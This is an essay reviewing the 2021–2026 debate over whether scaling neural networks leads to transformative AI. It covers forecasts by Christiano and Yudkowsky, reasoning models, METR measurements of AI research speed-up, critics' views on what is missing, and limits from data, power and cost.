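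The two men had earlier bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a chance of more than 16%, and Christiano about 8%. Longterm Wiki records Yudkowsky's forecast as correct. Yudkowsky, who doubted stacking more layers, was therefore less surprised by the result, probably because he was less sure about everything. A single outcome to which one forecaster gave twice the odds is weak evidence, but like the 2026 results, it indicates that Christiano's smooth trend was too slow.

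### Automated AI research

There is less evidence on AI research, and most of it concerns Anthropic. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

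Christiano expected bad judgment to be the weak point of an early self-improving system, and TasteVal comes close to measuring judgment. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and a research program also requires people to decide which problems are worth months of work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

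A doubling is close to what Christiano described. In the September 2021 conversation with colleagues, he expected AI's output to double in about a year while humans did the research, then in six months once AI took over, then in three. METR's figure matches the size of the first speedup, from a year to six months, but it measures something different, and AI has sped up the work at Anthropic without replacing the researchers.

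Christiano's test was whether he and Yudkowsky would both say that a system is "on track" to improve itself, and they have given no joint verdict. Current models seem to fit his description of such a system, or nearly fit it. They can propose improvements and judge them, they appear to be speeding up the development of their successors, and they are well past the level of the dumb kid. But no one has shown that a model could keep the process going without people.

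Companies have certainly made a serious effort, so the forecast to judge is "much higher", not the 10%. It was fairly good, but too vague for full marks.

It does not settle the argument about foom. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky expected progress to look more or less gradual until the runaway began, so he could lose many bets about the years before and still be right about the runaway. Christiano thought that being "on track to foom" came a very long way before actually fooming.

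### Was it "nothing clever"?

Christiano predicted a method as well as a result, so whether he was right also depends on how AI reached its current abilities. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on long reasoning. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

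DeepSeek described an unusually simple form of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company rewarded a base model for correct answers and for following a required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its written reasoning grew longer during training.

There is a good case that this took no special insight. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2021. AlphaGo Zero had used it, and Christiano had helped develop a version that learns from human ratings. Checking answers and rewarding the correct ones is about the first thing a researcher would try.

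On the other side, Christiano said that test-time strategies should treat the network as a black box, such as by asking a model the same question 100 times and taking the most common answer. Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the network so that it makes better use of the extra time. It also took a while to work. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, almost three years after the forecast.

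On balance, the technique seems to belong under "known training strategies", and Christiano deserves the credit. He named test-time compute as an ingredient when language models hardly used it. But his recipe was already broader than the slogan, and someone who had predicted progress from larger networks alone would have missed much of what happened.

Some skeptics accepted that reinforcement learning worked but doubted that more of it would lead to new ideas. Writing in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* before the results of autumn 2026, Ruthenis saw no equivalent in AI mathematics of "move 37", the AlphaGo move that astonished Go professionals in 2016. Ruthenis granted that enough reinforcement learning on a hard problem should in principle solve it. But a program that generates random proofs would also solve it in principle, so the important question is how much compute a solution takes.

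The evidence on that question has moved against the skeptics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, far more than blind search could manage. That figure doesn't show how many of the proofs contain a new concept, which is harder to count.

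Christiano's account of the method holds up well through the first reasoning models. Outsiders can't tell whether it holds for later ones, including the 2026 models, whose developers have not published their full training methods. If AI is now helping to improve those methods, they may contain a good deal that Christiano would have called clever.

### Success without understanding

Yudkowsky also complained that stacking layers produces systems nobody understands, whether or not the method has a ceiling. In a 2023 podcast discussion, whose transcript the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted on his blog, he said that AIs are "grown more than built" and end up as "giant inscrutable matrices" that nobody can decode. GPT-4 refuted the guess about output quality but not this complaint, because a method can work without its users knowing why. The complaint gets more serious the better the method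 works, because people then hand more important decisions to systems they cannot inspect.

In 2026 a commenter on LessWrong disputed the complaint's suggestion that a better field would have built AI from parts its designers understood, arguing that there was no such way to build it. Researchers had spent decades on programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Somebody first had to describe the problem in symbols, and nobody could write rules that turn the raw image of a kitchen into "there is the milk". On this view, ability at such tasks consists of an enormous number of special cases, the only compact description of a language model is the procedure that trained it, and the trained network has no short, hand-written equivalent.

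The commenter compared this with Microsoft Windows and Office, which together have something like 400 million lines of code, about as many as a small GPT-2 has parameters, supposedly because the software and the model both have to cover a huge range of situations. The comparison is loose, since a line of code is very different from a parameter. Another commenter objected that programmers can write Microsoft Word only because it reuses a modest number of simple components, and that someone who understands those components can change the program without knowing every detail.

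Some evidence from inside neural networks supports that objection. Researchers have found that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which is a sensible way to do arithmetic with them. So parts of a network can have a clean structure even if the whole does not. The failure of hand-written rules is good evidence that nobody could have built GPT-4 from understood parts by 2023, but much weaker evidence about how much people can learn from a network that already exists.

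A third participant pointed out that the reply also doesn't make scaled systems any safer. If no one can understand a network well enough to predict it, that is a reason to hesitate before making one smarter than people. The first commenter answered that safety might not require that much understanding. Engineers launching a rocket can calculate where it will be at each moment, but those building AI may have to settle for showing that training ends up somewhere in an acceptable region.

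## Is scaling enough for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes AI's effect on the world, so it doesn't mean quite the same thing as AGI. A system that took over half of all office work and most scientific research would probably count, even if it were very bad at other things people can do, such as telling jokes. Proving famous theorems wouldn't be enough unless the proofs led to large effects outside mathematics.

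People who think scaling is enough may be making any of three claims:

1. Larger pretraining runs will produce transformative AI with nothing added.
2. Companies must also scale reinforcement learning and test-time compute, but they already know all the ingredients.
3. Some ideas are still missing, but scaled-up systems will find them, because they will be doing the research.

Someone who thinks language models are a dead end can still accept the last claim, provided the dead end is good enough at research.

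### Does lower loss bring new abilities?

The usual case for scaling is that loss keeps falling as companies add compute, lower loss brings new abilities, and sufficiently able AI can automate AI research. The first claim is the best supported. OpenAI's base models kept improving through 2026, and faster than before, though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this argument. He agreed that loss would keep falling, and that a model which predicted text perfectly would have a large share of human abilities. But he doubted that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. A noticeable gain might take ten times the compute, or 10¹⁰⁰ times. The abilities people mean by AGI could all depend on the final reductions in loss, which are too small to measure.

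He had some evidence. On most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either the prompts had failed to bring out what GPT-3 could do, or the extra parameters had added very little. He thought prompting couldn't show which was true. A language model learns to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so a wrong answer may be a good imitation of their writing rather than a sign of inability. A researcher can test a mouse's abilities by putting food at the end of a maze, but a prompt gives GPT-3 no similar reward for a right answer.

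He also ran a Tumblr bot on four successively larger models and couldn't name one thing it had learned at any step. He expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but their reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities and achieve little. By the time he posted the draft, in November 2021, he no longer endorsed all of it.

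The forecast about reasoning was wrong. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved problems of this caliber.

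His doubt about loss held up better. Models became much better at reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for right answers. This counts against the claim that larger pretraining runs are enough on their own. They still matter, because a model must sometimes reach a right answer before reinforcement learning can reward it, and a better base model reaches more of them.

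### Can AI automate AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that mathematics is a preview of AI research. He concedes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and proofs are partly a means to it, whereas AI companies want a training recipe that works. Deep learning has made do without much theory for fifteen years. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

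His example is the transformer. Researchers already knew about attention before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale, so a system that tested thousands of ideas in small experiments might have rejected it.

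AI is doing more of the work of AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them to over $7,000 in one summer. These figures measure use, and a company could spend a lot on agents without getting much from them. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is better evidence, despite the redactions.

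If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the gains could compound. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Christiano's sequence of a year, six months and three months, any number of doublings fits into two years. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, one measured doubling can't show that the next will come sooner.

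Judgment may be the bottleneck. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In TasteVal, Claude chose experiments more efficiently than experts, which suggests the opposite, but the tasks were already defined. A research program also needs someone who can decide what is worth measuring, which is a different skill.

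### What the critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start what he called the age of scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that this age ran from 2020 to 2025, following an age of research from 2012 to 2020, and that the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said models did very well on tests but failed at ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He concluded that models generalize much worse than people do.

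The slowdown that some people expected did not come the following year. But Sutskever had predicted that progress would need new ideas, which is harder to check because companies keep their methods secret. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 could have come from scale or from the kind of research he was calling for.

Richard Sutton's complaint, which he made to Patel in September 2025, was more basic: a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns from what happens when it acts. He argued that without a goal in the world, a model has no standard for judging one action better than another, and can't be surprised by the result and learn from it. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, making language models another example of the bitter lesson.

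Reinforcement learning addresses part of this. A model that tries a proof, fails and adjusts its parameters is learning from the consequences of its actions. But this learning stops when the company releases the model. After that, the model can take notes and reread them, but even a month of work doesn't change its parameters. Sutton and many others think what's missing is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release.

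Patel takes this seriously despite his forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Models also need to learn quickly. If a new employee needs five or ten demonstrations of a task, a model that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, which no employer would tolerate.

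Commercial incentives might eventually help close the gap. Companies replace their models every few months, and a model that had learned one customer's business would have to start over after each upgrade, so continual learning hasn't been an obvious investment. It would become one if other gains stopped. This makes the problem look less like a fundamental limit, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to solve it.

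Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who long led AI research at Meta, thinks the problem is predicting text at all. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. His designs predict an abstract summary of the next moment of a video, since most of the pixels don't matter. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The largest language models train on roughly as much data in the form of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. *Beyond scaling* (2026) puts his bet against language models at $1.03 billion.

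One of LeCun's arguments makes a clear prediction. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is one in a thousand, the chance of a 10,000-token answer with no errors is about one in 22,000. Yet reasoning models often write that much and get the answer right. The argument fails because it treats errors as permanent, and these models can correct earlier mistakes. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. AI research happens mostly in text and code, but a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would also have to reach farms, factories and building sites.

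Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, agrees that AI has improved but denies that scaling is the reason. In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he credits most of the last couple of years' progress to the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, such as loops, conditional rules and Python interpreters. He calls this symbolic AI, the rule-based approach that neural networks were supposed to have replaced. His argument goes back to the 1990s, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. If every number in training ended in the same digit, the networks learned the examples but not the rule, and failed on numbers that ended in the other digit.

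Marcus is right that pretraining doesn't explain most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the harness doesn't explain it either. DeepSeek's model made its big gains on the AIME contest through reinforcement learning, without a code interpreter. Python already existed when GPT-2 was built, but GPT-2 couldn't have made good use of it. Later models could because they had learned to write useful programs and decide when to run them. Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning would be bad at formal reasoning and would need other mechanisms. The proofs of 2026 count against the first prediction, but they partly support the second, because many of them are verified by proof checkers, which are symbolic programs.

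Doubts like these used to be the majority view. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about AGI rather than transformative AI, and "current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything companies were doing. When the survey was published, the first reasoning model was six months old and no AI had yet won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the results reflect opinion in early 2025 and are a poor guide to what the same people would think now.

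### Would a missing idea take long to find?

Critics may be right that AI needs a new idea but wrong about how long it will take to arrive. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one version, the chance of waiting more than x further years is t/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this gives a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

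The rule is not based on any knowledge of AI, and its result depends on the starting date. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024, and starting from that date gives a 25% chance of the next such advance within eight months. The list also has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron, an early layered network, and modern deep learning.

Alexander's other argument doesn't depend on the rule. He argues that researchers already have plenty of proposals for new methods, which companies ignore because the current one still improves with more compute. If that stopped, companies would try the alternatives within months, on computers that already exist. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went to scaling up, which companies have now done. This is persuasive if one of the proposals works and suits existing hardware.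 But if the missing idea is one that nobody has had yet, a large data center won't help much until a person or an AI comes up with it.

### Data, power and money

Scaling could also stop because training text runs out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, some 200 times what Chinchilla trained on, and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If data should grow with the square root of compute, that much text is enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a thousand times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Larger runs would need repeated, synthetic or nontext data for pretraining. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage on tasks where a program can check the answers, because the model learns from its own attempts.

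Power is more of a construction problem. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, while a large nuclear reactor supplies about one. Epoch had concluded in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is slightly more compute than the hypothetical giant GPT that Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about in 2021 would have used, so someone may try to train a model on that scale.

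Epoch also found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and expected it to pass a billion dollars by 2027. AI companies' total spending is far higher, because they also need computers for experiments and for serving customers. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) puts AI capital spending by the end of the decade at more than $10 trillion. In that interview, Patel and the analyst Dylan Patel discuss whether borrowing on this scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

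Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by less than the one before. Under the Chinchilla formula with its published constants, the next four increases after Chinchilla lower it by roughly 0.07, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, though the fourth takes a thousand times as much compute as the first. Whether the later increases are worthwhile depends on how much the small drops matter. Branwen thought the late drops would bring the most intelligence, and nostalgebraist worried that they would be out of reach. Investors are in effect betting that Branwen is right or that better methods will arrive in time.

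### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's time horizons are the most watched measure of how fast AI is approaching useful independent work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If horizons kept doubling at that pace, they would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little under two years.

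These numbers are noisy. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure was close to her first guess, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so the two are hard to compare directly.

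A bigger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By his numbers, a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on the chart corresponds to about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI, but this overstates the gap because the two figures are not for the same model. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a 33-fold gap is hard to explain away, and it fits Sutskever's complaint that models do better on tests than at work. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant gap of that size would delay the extrapolated dates by about a year and a half. Naam thinks the gap is growing,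 which would make the delay much longer.

Patel had those doubts himself earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of why he changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research, because it also rewards persistence and wide knowledge on well-defined problems.

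Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, isn't convinced that scaling is enough for transformative AI. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear soon after that.

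Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of computers. Kokotajlo thinks they could keep finding ways to use it better, with each improvement speeding up the next. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect this to continue through many tenfold gains. The history of the transformer gives him some support, since ideas that only help at larger scale would be hard to discover with a fixed stock of computers. Even so, Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and robots will fold laundry about as fast as people do.
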